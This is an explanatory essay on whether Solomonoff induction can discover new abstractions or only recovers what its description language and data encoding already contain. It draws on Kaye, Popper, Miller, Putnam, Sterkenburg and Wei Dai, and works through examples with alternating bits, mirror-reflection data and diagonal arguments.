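# Can Solomonoff induction discover new abstractions, or only re-derive what its encoding contains?

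## What is Solomonoff induction, and what would it mean for it to discover an abstraction?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method of prediction. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions of what comes next. Ray Solomonoff set it out in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), with few rigorous results, and Leonid Levin made it precise around 1970.

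Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference, which philosophers have worked on since well before Hume. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is much less enthusiastic and thinks that any learning method people can actually run still needs restrictive assumptions of its own. A narrower worry is whether the method can discover new concepts. It starts with every program as a candidate, so it may only be picking from a stock that somebody fixed in advance by choosing a programming language.

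### Predicting the next bit

A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. After each bit, it has to assign a probability to the next bit being 0 and a probability to it being 1. Many problems can be put in this form. Rathmanner and Hutter treat tomorrow's weather, the color of the next raven, and even concept learning and classification as questions about how a sequence continues.

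To learn from past data, the method needs starting probabilities that don't make all sequences of the same length equally likely. If they did, a hundred 1s in a row would have probability 2^-100, about 10^-30, the same as any other string of a hundred bits. Past bits would give no information about future ones, so the next bit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1. Yet anyone who saw a hundred 1s would suspect that some simple process produced them, as Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) point out in *Algorithmic probability*.

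Solomonoff's idea was to use coin flips to generate a *program* instead of the data itself, and then have a computer run the program to produce the data. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that this makes the description of the history uniformly random, rather than the history itself.

The computer, U, has to be a universal machine, one that can imitate any other computer given the right instructions. It reads its program and writes its output from left to right, and it never erases a bit it has written. If each bit of the program is chosen by a fair coin flip, any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^-n. So a particular 10-bit program has about one chance in a thousand, and a particular 20-bit program about one in a million.

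Now let x be the data so far. The probability that U, running on coin flips, outputs something that begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p), summed over every minimal program p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. "Minimal" means that no initial segment of p is already enough to make U output x. Without that condition the sum would count a 12-bit program once for itself and again for each of its continuations. M is the universal prior.

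Prediction is then one division. The probability that the next bit is b, after x, is

M(xb) / M(x).

The numerator counts the programs that produce x and then b; the denominator counts everything that produces x. Programs whose output conflicts with the data drop out, and the rest keep their weights relative to one another. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. (One wrinkle: some programs output x and then nothing more, ever, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1. Rescaling fixes this.)

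Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes this procedure equivalently as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. The two descriptions match because U is a universal machine. The first part of a program specifies which other machine U imitates, and the remaining bits are that machine's input. The first part is something like a law, possibly a probabilistic one such as "a coin that lands heads 70% of the time", and the remaining bits, when random, determine the chance outcomes. A law that takes d bits to state gets a weight of at least 2^-d.

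The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a given reference machine, the universal computer people have agreed to measure program lengths on. A million alternating bits have low complexity because a short loop produces them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits because the program must more or less contain the string. For sequences that keep growing, the natural variant is the length of the shortest program whose output *begins* with x. That program supplies the largest single term in the sum for M(x), but the sum still includes all the others. Hutter and colleagues connect this with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and Occam's advice to favor the simple ones.

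If a computable process μ, random or not, generates the bits, the predictions converge with probability 1 to μ's probabilities. The expected squared errors over the infinite sequence add up to at most K(μ)·ln 2/2, where K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits. For a process of 12 bits, this bound is about 4.2. No program can calculate M exactly, because it would have to determine which programs eventually output x and which run forever without doing so.

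### An example with ten bits

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. Here are two programs that produce them:

- "Repeat 01." Say it takes 12 bits.
- "Print these ten bits, then ones." Say it takes 20 bits: ten for the instructions and ten for the literal string.

These lengths are invented. The real lengths would depend on the reference machine, and how much that matters is a large, separate question.

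Both programs fit the data perfectly, so their relative probability depends only on their weights. "Repeat 01" has weight 2^-12, or 1 in 4,096, and the other program has weight 2^-20, or 1 in 1,048,576. The odds are therefore 2^8, or 256 to 1, in favor of "Repeat 01". It continues with 0, while the other program continues with 1. If these were the only programs, the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 would be 256/257, about 99.6%.

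If the next bit is 1, "repeat 01" is ruled out and the copying program gets all the weight. If it is 0, that copying program is ruled out, but a similar one, "print these eleven bits, then ones", still fits the data. It is 21 bits long, so the odds are 512 to 1 in favor of "repeat 01". Each further bit that fits the pattern doubles those odds, because a copying program has to grow with the data and "repeat 01" doesn't. After a thousand alternating bits, the copying program needs 1,010 bits and "repeat 01" still needs 12.

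A stronger rival than copying is the program "Print 01 five hundred times, then ones." It also fits a thousand alternating bits, and it only has to store the number 500, which takes about nine bits. The whole program might be about 30 bits long, and there is a similar one for every possible switching point. This is why the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to the pattern continuing gets close to 1 but doesn't reach it.

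The estimate of 12 bits may be about right if the language supplies repetition as a primitive, an operation that programs can use without defining it. Otherwise, the program has to build a loop from what the language does have, such as jumps and comparisons, which makes it longer. So when the inductor settles on "repeat 01", whether it has discovered repetition or the language's designer supplied it depends on what "discover" means.

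### Two things that people call "the encoding"

"Encoding" here can mean either the description language or the data encoding. The *description language* is the code that programs for the reference machine are written in, and it determines how long each program is. The *data encoding* is the rule that turns observations into the string of bits to be predicted.

Suppose a weather station writes 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. If wet and dry days alternate, its record is 0101010101. A second station writes 1 whenever a day differs from the day before and 0 otherwise, so its record of the same weather is a row of 1s. This change in the data encoding changes the string, and the leading program becomes "repeat 1". If we instead keep the first station's record but switch to a reference machine with no primitive for repetition, the string stays the same and only the lengths of the programs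 change.

The two choices also cause different problems. A data encoding can permanently discard information. Neither station records the temperature, so no description language can recover it from the string, except for what can be inferred from the pattern of rain. Switching from one universal language to another discards no information, but it makes some programs longer and others shorter.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. Max Kaye's unfinished *[draft] an inductive proof that SI isn't useful* (2020) imagines a machine on which the bits 1100 are a program that outputs 1 and halts, and then a stream of data in which 1 means "the data matched our theory". The description language determines what 1100 does, while the data encoding reduces an experiment to one bit of success or failure, but Kaye uses the word "alphabet" for both. Something similar happens in a comment by Ian Televan under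 Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021). Televan imagines improving the compiler, which turns programs into output, until every string of bits is a valid program and no two programs do the same job. He says such a compiler starts to look like an encoder, and choosing it seems to him harder than the induction. His worry is about the description language, not how the world was turned into bits.

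### Three things "discovering a new abstraction" may mean

An abstraction is a reusable component, defined once and referred to many times, that captures something common to many cases. "Prime number" is one, and so are "loop" and "angle of incidence". To discover a new one might mean any of the following:

- **(a)** reaching a hypothesis outside the original space;
- **(b)** acquiring a reusable component that makes later data cheaper to describe;
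- **(c)** producing a concept that a person can read and explain with.

Sense (a) is the most demanding. A Solomonoff inductor's original space is everything that programs for U can compute, so (a) would require the inductor to end up giving weight to something that had none at the start. A hypothesis that rises from a weight of 2^-500 to near certainty doesn't qualify, because it was already in the space, even though it may look just like a new idea from the outside.

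For (b), the question is whether seeing some data reduces the number of bits needed to encode other data, whether or not the component was expressible beforehand. Because probabilities convert into bits, we can measure this. After data x, encoding further data y takes -log2 of M(xy)/M(x) bits. Suppose x is a long list of primes and y is some quite different sequence that also depends on which numbers are prime. If y takes fewer bits after x than it would have without x, the inductor has carried something over. It doesn't store the component separately, so the component has to be inside the programs that hold most of the weight after x. Solomonoff was interested in this sort of reuse early on. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, his "An Inductive Inference Machine", from the 1950s, already stressed using previous solutions to solve more complex problems.

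Sense (c) depends on a reader. Kaye's example is the law of reflection, which says that light leaves a mirror at the same angle at which it arrived. He grants that an inductor might find a program that predicts the light correctly. But he objects that the program won't state the law in any straightforward way, and nobody will learn anything by looking at it, unless someone has built "angle", "incidence" and "reflect" into the language beforehand. Rathmanner and Hutter wouldn't be much troubled by this, because they want induction for making good decisions. For that, they say, only the predictions matter and not the models, however satisfying people find the models. M also outputs only probabilities, so to get a concept out of it, someone would have to extract one of the heavily weighted programs and try to read it.

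A discovery can meet one of these three senses without meeting the others. An ordinary file compressor stores strings that have already appeared and refers back to them, which is a crude case of (b), but no one has used the result to explain anything. A student who already knows what angles are and what "equal" means can put together the law of reflection from those parts, which is (c) without (a).

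Critics of Solomonoff induction claim that it can learn only what its description language can already express, and that whoever chose the language therefore did the creative work before any data arrived. They add that whether a description is short depends on the reference machine, and that the choice of machine is arbitrary.

Defenders reply that a universal language can define new concepts from old ones, so having few primitives doesn't limit what its programs can express. Defining a useful component once and then referring to it can also make a program much shorter than spelling it out every time, and Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight.

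## Why do critics say the knowledge is already in the encoding?

The most direct argument for this is in Max Kaye's September 2020 draft, which is also the source of the law of reflection example. Kaye calls the draft unfinished and doesn't know whether he will ever finish it, so it would be unfair to judge him on its exact wording. But he explains his reasoning step by step, which makes it easier to see where it goes wrong.

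### Kaye's argument

Kaye hopes to show that Solomonoff induction can't do anything productive with certain alphabets, and maybe not with any alphabet whose symbols mean something. By "alphabet" he means both a machine's instructions and the symbols in the data. He wants to use mathematical induction, which, unlike Solomonoff induction, is a method of proof and doesn't predict from data. It proves that something is true of every whole number by proving it for the first one and then showing that if it is true of one number, it is true of the next. Kaye would use alphabets in place of numbers.

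His first case is the machine on which 1100 means "output 1 and halt", fed by experimenters who write down 1 whenever the data matched their theory. If the theory is right, Solomonoff induction correctly settles on 1100. (Strictly speaking, a program that halts after a single 1 only fits a record one bit long. For a longer record, 1100 would have to mean "output 1 forever", but that's easy to fix.)

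Nobody learns anything from this. Kaye objects that the useful work was over before the inductor started. The experimenters came up with the theory, worked out its predictions, ran the experiment and judged whether the result agreed. The inductor got only a row of 1s.

People sometimes keep records like this too. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained it with the theory, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that it was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. In Kaye's format, Adler's experience is a string of a thousand 1s. A Solomonoff inductor would predict another 1 and would probably be right, but it would only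 be predicting how Adler would interpret the next case.

To give the inductor better data, Kaye replaces the symbol for "the data matched our theory" with several more basic symbols. These might represent, for example, the coordinates that photons arrived from and what the instruments measured. The inductor then has something left to find out, such as what produced the photons.

But Kaye thinks the new symbols have the same problem, because someone had to know what photons are, how they interact with things, what coordinates are, and even what a room is. If the alphabet also had symbols for the ways photons come about, its designer would already have worked out where these photons came from. Kaye accepts that the inductor would find a program that fits, but he thinks people wouldn't learn anything from it that they didn't already know.

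The remaining alphabets have symbols that don't carry any ideas, and Kaye says people have no straightforward way to figure out what a program written in them does. For this case he uses the mirror example, claiming that "angle", "incidence" and "reflect" have to be built in beforehand.

Here is the argument with its premises numbered:

1. Somebody has to fix the symbols before the inductor sees any data.
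2. A symbol that means something to people carries an idea that somebody already had.
3. Replacing it with more basic meaningful symbols doesn't help, because they carry ideas as well.
4. With symbols like these, the inductor's best program contains only concepts that somebody put into the symbols, so people learn nothing new from it.
5. With symbols that carry no ideas, people can't read the program, so they learn nothing from it either.

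If premises 4 and 5 are both true, the choice of alphabet doesn't matter. Premise 5 is about whether people can read a program, not whether the program has found anything, so premise 4 is the important one for discovery. Kaye writes as though premise 4 followed from the first three.

### Why observation needs a theory

The first three premises are older than Kaye's draft and belong to critical rationalism, Karl Popper's view that people gain knowledge by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. On this view, nobody gets a theory by generalizing from observations, because observing already requires some theory.

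The lecture with the Adler story, reprinted as the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1962), contains most of the relevant arguments. In one of them, Popper recalls telling a class of physics students in Vienna to take a pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked him what he wanted them to observe. They were right to ask, because an observer needs some question or interest to select what to observe. Writing the observation down also requires words for properties, and those words already group some things together and separate others.

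Popper makes the same point about repetition. He cites a report in which somebody held a lighted cigarette near the noses of some young puppies, who sniffed at it once and turned away. A few days later, the mere sight of a cigarette made them jump back and sneeze, and so did a rolled-up piece of white paper. The puppies reacted to the paper as a repetition of the cigarette, though a different animal might not have. So a learner needs some way of telling what counts as "the same again" before it can learn from repetition, and it can't have learned this from repetition. Popper thinks that if we trace this back far enough, we get to inborn expectations, which can be wrong, such as a baby's expectation that someone will feed it.

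Popper then imagines an induction machine in a simple world, such as a sequence of colored counters, where it learns which colors follow which. He has no doubt that someone could build it, but its builders would have to decide in advance what its world consists of, which things count as similar, and what kinds of laws it can discover. He concludes that the builders have already interpreted the world for the machine. This is the closest argument to Kaye's in the older literature.

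Of these three decisions, the one about what the world consists of clearly applies to Solomonoff induction, because somebody has to choose the data encoding. The other two matter little. The only similarity the builders have to fix is that all 1s are alike and all 0s are alike, whereas Popper's machine gets its counters already sorted by color. Each program can then group the bits in its own way, for example as a list of pairs or as rows of a hundred. The builders also barely restrict the kinds of laws, because the inductor considers any law that a program can compute.

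David Miller, a philosopher at Warwick who defends Popper's view, makes the point about similarity more carefully. In *Machine Guessing* (2018), he imagines an agent that acts and gets a good result. To learn from this, the agent needs a rule like "actions of type X lead to outcomes of type Z". The hard part is deciding which types the action and the outcome belong to, which Miller says the agent can't learn from the action and the outcome themselves. Someone who eats a red berry and feels ill could draw a conclusion about berries, about red things, or about eating before noon.

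I think Miller is right about this, but Solomonoff induction can use his solution too. He says hypotheses have to come first. The learner makes guesses, experience eliminates some of them, and the right types are the ones in the surviving guesses. A Solomonoff inductor starts with every program and drops those that conflict with the data, so it doesn't need to know the right types beforehand either.

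A real disagreement remains, because the inductor gives more weight to the shorter survivors, while Miller thinks any rule for generating hypotheses is itself just another guess. He is writing about work in artificial intelligence such as Victor Finn's JSM method, though, not about Solomonoff. Finn describes the method as combining induction with analogy and abduction, the forming of hypotheses that would explain the data. Miller thinks machine learning may be impressive engineering but tells us little about how science works.

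### The 2011 debate on LessWrong

In April 2011 a LessWrong thread called *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* applied these ideas to Solomonoff induction. One participant called the method another failed attempt to solve a misconceived problem. This critic said that science starts with problems and that scientists collect data to test theories they already have. Without a theory, the critic said, they wouldn't know which data were relevant.

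The critic also objected that an inductor rejects a theory as soon as it conflicts with the data, even though the theory may be correct and someone may have misinterpreted the data.

This second complaint isn't very strong. The inductor can't change the string, but a program can treat part of the string as a mistake. Suppose a law correctly gives 999 of the 1,000 angles in a table, and the other one is a misprint. Adding an exception to the law takes about 25 bits, with ten to identify the row, seven to give the misprinted angle in whole degrees, and the rest for the instruction. Without the law, a program would have to list all 1,000 angles, which takes about 7,000 bits. So the misprint rules out the law on its own, but the law with one exception becomes the favored hypothesis.

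The complaint about relevance is stronger. The most useful reply in the thread was that scientists aren't in the same situation as a Solomonoff inductor, because they can choose what to work on, they can design their own experiments, and they have no stable boundary between data and theory. If scientists had to do the inductor's job of predicting a stream of data as it comes in, either the inductor would eventually stop making mistakes or the scientists would keep making them too.

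That's a good defense of Solomonoff induction as a way of predicting, but it still requires someone else to choose the stream. Another participant described the dispute as one between "small-world" and "large-world" Bayesians. Small-worlders fit a model to the data and think some other process has to take over when no version of the model fits. Large-worlders say the universal prior makes that other process unnecessary, since it already includes every computable alternative. The participant complained that small-worlders can only give the other process names, like "criticism" or "human judgment", but wasn't convinced by the large-worlders either.

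The large-worlders seem to me to have the better answer about models. But the universal prior doesn't help with deciding what to record. For example, if a weather station has no thermometer, none of the programs can add one.

### Two records of the same experiment

Premise 1 is true, and premises 2 and 3 are at least plausible. We can test whether premise 4 follows by recording Kaye's mirror experiment in two ways.

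Suppose a lab shines a narrow beam of light at a flat mirror 1,000 times, from a different direction each time. An assistant uses a protractor to measure the angles at which the light arrives and leaves, and records both in whole degrees. At seven bits per angle, the table is 14,000 bits long.

Meanwhile, a camera films the experiment from the side. Smoke in the room makes the beam visible as a bright V with its point on the mirror. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, and each pixel is 1 if it's bright and 0 if it's dark. The record lists the pixels row by row and picture by picture, for a total of 10 million bits. It has no column for angles, and it doesn't mark where the mirror is or where one row of pixels ends and the next begins.

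The description language shouldn't have "angle" built in either, so we'll assume the reference machine's primitives are operations like addition, comparison and jumps.

Much of Kaye's complaint is correct for the table. The assistant already had the concept of an angle and knew which beam was coming in and which was going out. The assistant put the two measurements side by side and left out everything else, including the color of the light. An inductor given this table can discover at most that the two columns are equal, not the concept of an angle.

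A Solomonoff inductor also can't do much about a badly designed table of observations. Popper mentions that before William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood, most people who dissected hearts observed the wrong things, namely the ones they expected to see. If they had put those observations in a table, a Solomonoff inductor would have learned to predict the table.

Even for the table, Kaye is wrong to say that people would learn nothing new. People can have two columns of angles without knowing how they are related. Ptolemy had tables of angles for light passing from air into water in the second century, but nobody found the sine law that describes them until many centuries later. Kaye makes an exception for things people could easily have found by statistical analysis, but that exception covers a lot, including the law of reflection if the data come as a table of angles.

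To predict the pixels well, a program has to capture that the rows are 100 bits long, that the bright pixels lie on two straight lines, and how those lines are related. Suppose that the light always comes from the left and hits the mirror in the middle of the picture, and that both arms of the V reach the top row. The inductor reads the left arm first. A program that doesn't relate the arms then has to specify which of 50 places in the top row the right arm occupies. That takes about 5.6 bits per picture, or about 5,600 bits over 1,000 pictures. A program that computes the right arm from the left one saves all of these, so it needs fewer bits in total as long as the extra code takes fewer than 5,600 bits.

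The law of reflection may well need a fair amount of code. "Light leaves at the same angle at which it arrived" is short only because English has a word for angles. Elliot Temple, another critic of Solomonoff induction, points out that what is short in English isn't necessarily short in code, and that most of our intuition in favor of short explanations comes from English. A program that starts from addition and comparison needs code for whatever it uses in place of the word. But 5,600 bits is 700 bytes, which is a lot of room for a little geometry.

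The program might not use angles. With the mirror flat and the camera level, it could use the rule that the two arms are equally far from the middle in every row, which is the law of reflection in a different form. If the lab starts tilting the mirror between pictures, that rule stops working, and the program needs something more like a direction measured relative to the mirror. Either way, it has to construct something that functions as an angle, which nobody put into the pixels.

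So premise 4 is false for the pixels, though the first three are true. People fixed the symbols in advance, and the symbols carry ideas, since people had to design a camera, decide how bright a pixel must be to count as bright, and choose to point the camera at a mirror. But those ideas don't include the equality of the two angles, or the concept of an angle.

### Where the argument slips

Kaye goes from "somebody has to fix the *primitives* beforehand" to "somebody has to fix the *concepts* beforehand". In his first case, the two are the same, because the symbol 1 means "the data matched our theory", and that one primitive contains everything anyone could conclude from the record.

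A proof by mathematical induction would have to show that this feature carries over from each alphabet to the next, but it's lost at the first replacement. The symbols for photons and coordinates contain some ideas, but they don't specify what produced the photons. To include that in the alphabet, Kaye has to add further symbols for how photons come about. The much weaker claim that the symbols always contain some idea or other does carry over. Popper's arguments support this weaker claim, which is compatible with the inductor building concepts that nobody gave it.

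Kaye seems to have noticed something like this. Right after the mirror example, he adds in parentheses that "SI+" can produce some programs that aren't straightforward, through "jumps in the usefulness of certain abstractions". He doesn't define SI+, but it seems to mean an extended version of Solomonoff induction. He says he'll come back to this, but the draft ends before he does. If an abstraction can become useful to the inductor during induction, then not every concept in its programs has to come from the person who chose the alphabet. Kaye could still object that nobody would be able to read those programs, but that is a separate point, covered by premise 5.

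## What can a universal description language express, and what can it not?

An inductor's primitives are fixed in advance, but in a universal language they don't limit what its programs can compute. A few simple operations are enough to compute everything that any other programming language can.

### From counting to prime numbers

In one language, programs work on numbered boxes, each holding a whole number. One instruction adds 1 to a box. Another subtracts 1 from a box or, if the box already holds 0, jumps to a different line of the program. A third prints a 0, and a fourth prints a 1.

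The language has no instructions for adding, checking divisibility or testing for primes, but a program can do all three with the instructions it has. It can add box B to box A by repeatedly taking 1 from B and putting 1 into A until B is empty. Repeated addition gives multiplication, and repeated subtraction shows whether one number divides another. A loop over possible divisors then tests whether a number is prime, so a program can print 1 at every prime position and 0 everywhere else.

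The same four instructions are enough to write an interpreter, a program that takes a coded list of another machine's instructions and carries them out. A program in this language can therefore compute anything that a program in another language can, by interpreting that program. According to the Church-Turing thesis, these computations include every procedure anyone could carry out by following fixed rules. The thesis isn't a theorem, because "procedure" is an informal notion, but the many precise definitions that mathematicians have proposed all turned out to be equivalent.

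So every computable pattern is expressible in every universal language. The program may be very long, which affects its weight but not whether it is there. (Whether building "prime" out of counting amounts to acquiring a new concept is a further question, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about people.)

### A learner that can't detect alternation

Some learners do leave out simple patterns. Consider one that treats every sequence as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and starts with all biases equally likely. Its predictions follow Laplace's rule of succession: after t bits, the probability that the next one is 1 is

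(number of 1s so far + 1) / (t + 2).

This formula does not depend on the order of the bits. On the sequence 010101..., the rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. None of its hypotheses makes the next bit depend on the previous one, so it cannot learn the pattern from any amount of data.

*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) describes how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap derived the same rule from symmetry requirements while trying to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Hilary Putnam objected that a good inductive method must be able to learn that position in a sequence matters. His example was the hypothesis that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He was willing to consider laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it, which would include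 alternation but not the prime-number pattern.

So the critics are right about the coin-bias learner, because whoever chose its hypotheses decided what it could discover. But a Solomonoff inductor has both the alternating program and the prime-number program in its mixture from the start. We still need to show that being in the mixture is enough.

### What a place in the mixture guarantees

Number the hypotheses μ1, μ2, μ3 and so on. Each μi is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite string, and each has a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture assigns a string x the probability

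ξ(x) = w(1)·μ1(x) + w(2)·μ2(x) + w(3)·μ3(x) + ...

None of these terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i)·μi(x).

This property is called dominance, and it immediately limits how badly the mixture can predict. Suppose we charge a predictor -log2 q bits whenever it gave probability q to the bit that came up. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/4 costs two. This charge is the log loss. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive bits gives the probability of the whole string, so a predictor's total loss on x is -log2 of the probability it assigned to x. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of μi by

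log2( μi(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ log2( 1 / w(i) ) = -log2 w(i).

A hypothesis with weight 2^-d can beat the mixture by at most d bits in total, no matter how long the data sequence is or what produced it.

The program "repeat 01", with an invented length of 12 bits, predicts an alternating sequence perfectly, so the mixture loses at most 12 bits in total, however long the sequence runs. Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits on the first thousand bits of that sequence, slightly more than the 1,000 lost by giving each bit even odds.

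Suppose the shortest program that captures a complicated concept is 500 bits long and predicts the data perfectly. Each time the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it incurs at least one bit of log loss, so this can happen at most 500 times. These failures could all come at the beginning or be spread over a billion observations, so the bound doesn't limit how long the inductor might take to learn the concept.

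This nearly settles sense (a) of discovery, reaching a hypothesis outside the original space. A Solomonoff inductor can't discover anything in this sense, because hypotheses outside its space have zero weight and updating can't raise a weight of zero. But the space already contains every computable pattern, so this limit doesn't rule out any of them.

The Solomonoff mixture can learn to predict some processes that aren't in its hypothesis space. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is a number whose digits no program can print. No hypothesis in the mixture has exactly that bias, but the mixture includes Laplace's rule, which can estimate any bias from the counts of heads and tails. Over a million tosses, the rule loses on average only about ten bits more than a predictor that knows the exact bias. The mixture's loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length, in bits, of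 the program for the rule.

### A sequence that defeats any given program

Putnam's main argument against Carnap, published in 1963, sets two requirements for an inductive method. The method must eventually pick up every computable pattern, not just those involving prime numbers, and it must itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. Putnam proved that no method can meet both requirements.

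Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Given any computable predictor p, we build a sequence one bit at a time. If p, run on the bits so far, gives 1 a probability above one half, the next bit is 0. Otherwise, it is 1.

Since p is a program, this procedure is a program too, and the sequence is computable. But p never gives the correct next bit more than a probability of one half, so it loses at least one bit at every step forever. (If p's probabilities can only be approximated, approximations to within 0.01 will do. The correct bit then never gets more than 0.51.)

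Applied to Laplace's rule, Putnam's construction produces the sequence 101010... The rule starts by giving 1 a probability of 1/2, so we write 1. It then gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so we write 0. The counts are now equal, so the probability returns to 1/2 and we write 1 again. This alternation is the simplest pattern that the coin-bias learner can't detect. If we add alternation to the learner's hypotheses, the construction produces another sequence that the improved learner can't predict.

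The Solomonoff inductor learns all of these sequences. If p is a program of 10,000 bits, the program that builds the sequence is only slightly longer, and its length limits the inductor's total loss. The inductor therefore can't be computable, because if it were, we could run the construction on it and get a computable sequence that it never learns. The same argument applies to any method that learns every computable pattern, so the uncomputability isn't specific to Solomonoff's definition.

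Solomonoff induction leaves out no computable pattern, but every program that people can actually run has some computable pattern it will never learn. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to anything that approximates Solomonoff induction, which weakens the defenders' case more than they usually admit. But Putnam's proof supplies only a very peculiar pattern, one that requires running the predictor itself at every step. It gives no reason to think that a good working program would miss prime numbers or angles.

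Putnam thought that scientists could escape his argument because they propose hypotheses as they go along and predict with the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it.

In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg builds on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour to argue that Putnam lets his scientists receive hypotheses from outside but denies Carnap the same advantage. If a program generates the proposed hypotheses, then that program and the rule for choosing among them form a single computable predictor, which Putnam's diagonal argument defeats. If the proposals include every computable hypothesis, no program can generate them. A Bayesian who was also allowed to receive hypotheses from outside could do just as well as Putnam's scientists.

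Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument leaves two possibilities. Either science can't discover some computable patterns, or science isn't a computable process. Critical rationalists who credit people with bold guesses that no machine could make would need the second to be true, but nothing in Putnam's proof supports it over the first.

### How Solomonoff and Levin try to escape

No program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every whole number, and no others. The proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose a program could list them as f1, f2, f3 and so on, and define g(n) as fn(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always gives an answer, so it should be on the list. But g differs from each fn at n, which is a contradiction.

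If we also allow functions whose computation sometimes runs forever, a program can list them all by listing every program. If g is the 50th function, then g(50) should still equal g(50) + 1, but this is no longer a contradiction if the computation of g(50) never ends.

Solomonoff and Levin's approach does the same for probabilities. It admits programs that print some bits and then get stuck, which is why M's probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1. Mathematicians call rules that allow this shortfall *semi-measures*. The approach also requires semi-measures to be only *semi-computable* rather than computable. This means that some program can produce estimates of each probability that never go down and that approach the true value, even though nobody can tell how close they have come.

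The universal prior M is a semi-computable semi-measure. We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of the minimal programs found to print x. This total rises toward M(x). M also dominates every other semi-computable semi-measure. No computable measure dominates all computable measures.

This suggests a defense of M along the lines of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. He conceded that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but he hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. If the semi-computable semi-measures represented all possible methods of prediction, the loss bound would similarly show that M does nearly as well as any other method on any data.

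Sterkenburg argued against this defense in earlier work and repeats the objection in his 2026 chapter. Prediction uses the ratio M(xb)/M(x), and the estimate of this ratio can fall even as the estimates of M(xb) and M(x) rise. For example, if we find another program that prints x and then 0, the estimated probability of 1 after x goes down.

No other way of estimating the ratio from below can work either. Suppose some program could produce rising estimates of M's predictions. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until an estimate shows that M gives another 1 a probability above one half, then writing a 0, and repeating these steps forever. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with only 1s would be computable and M would learn to predict it. The whole sequence is also computable, but M gives more than half of the probability to the wrong bit before each of its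 infinitely many 0s. That contradicts the loss bound, so no such program exists. Leike and Hutter proved this in 2015 by a different route.

M's predictions are still computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to them but may rise or fall along the way. If we count all such predictors as possible methods, Putnam's original construction applies again, now using an oracle for the halting problem (the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops). Sterkenburg shows that moving to still weaker notions of computability in the standard hierarchy doesn't avoid the construction, because a version of it works at every level.

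A further, practical objection is that anyone who needs a prediction by a deadline has to stop improving the estimate. If the rule for when to stop is computable, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and there is a pattern it can't learn. If the rule isn't computable, it's hard to see how anyone could follow the method.

These objections seem decisive against calling Solomonoff induction the best possible *method*, but they don't affect the theorem that M's loss is bounded relative to every computable hypothesis. However, Sterkenburg points out that if we no longer require a method to be computable, a mixture over the computable measures gives the same guarantee for computable patterns without semi-measures.

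### A box that solves the halting problem

The remaining candidates for sense (a) are uncomputable hypotheses. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai argues that people can take some of these seriously, although a formal prior gives them no weight.

His first argument uses a theorem of Alfred Tarski, which implies that a sufficiently strong formal system can't define truth for its own statements. Dai imagines a more powerful version of Solomonoff induction that weighs descriptions in second-order logic, which can refer to arbitrary properties of things as well as to the things themselves. An alien then claims to have a device that can tell whether any statement in this logic is true. Tarski's theorem implies that the logic contains no finite description of such a device, so the inductor gives the alien's claim a probability of zero. Most of us would doubt the alien but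 still give the claim a small positive probability.

For ordinary Solomonoff induction, a less powerful device is enough, one that can determine whether any given program will eventually halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

One commenter objected that Dai's device is inconceivable, since we could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this question. Dai replied that the device only has to answer questions about the logic, not about the universe that contains it. This reply also works for the halting box, because the box isn't a program and only takes questions about programs.

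Dai's other argument is a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that no short phrase describes". Take any probability distribution P over infinitely many objects, listed in some order, and let x be the first object to which P gives a probability below some extremely small number. That sentence is a short description of x. A prior that favors short descriptions should therefore give x a much higher probability than P does. Since this works for any P, Dai concludes that no formal prior can fully capture our preference for simple hypotheses.

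Another commenter noted that this sentence isn't a description under Solomonoff induction, because nobody can use it to compute x. Dai accepts this but thinks a short description should count even when it can't be used in a computation, because we can't rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find x. So the Berry argument also relies on a device that no program can imitate, and the halting box is a clearer test.

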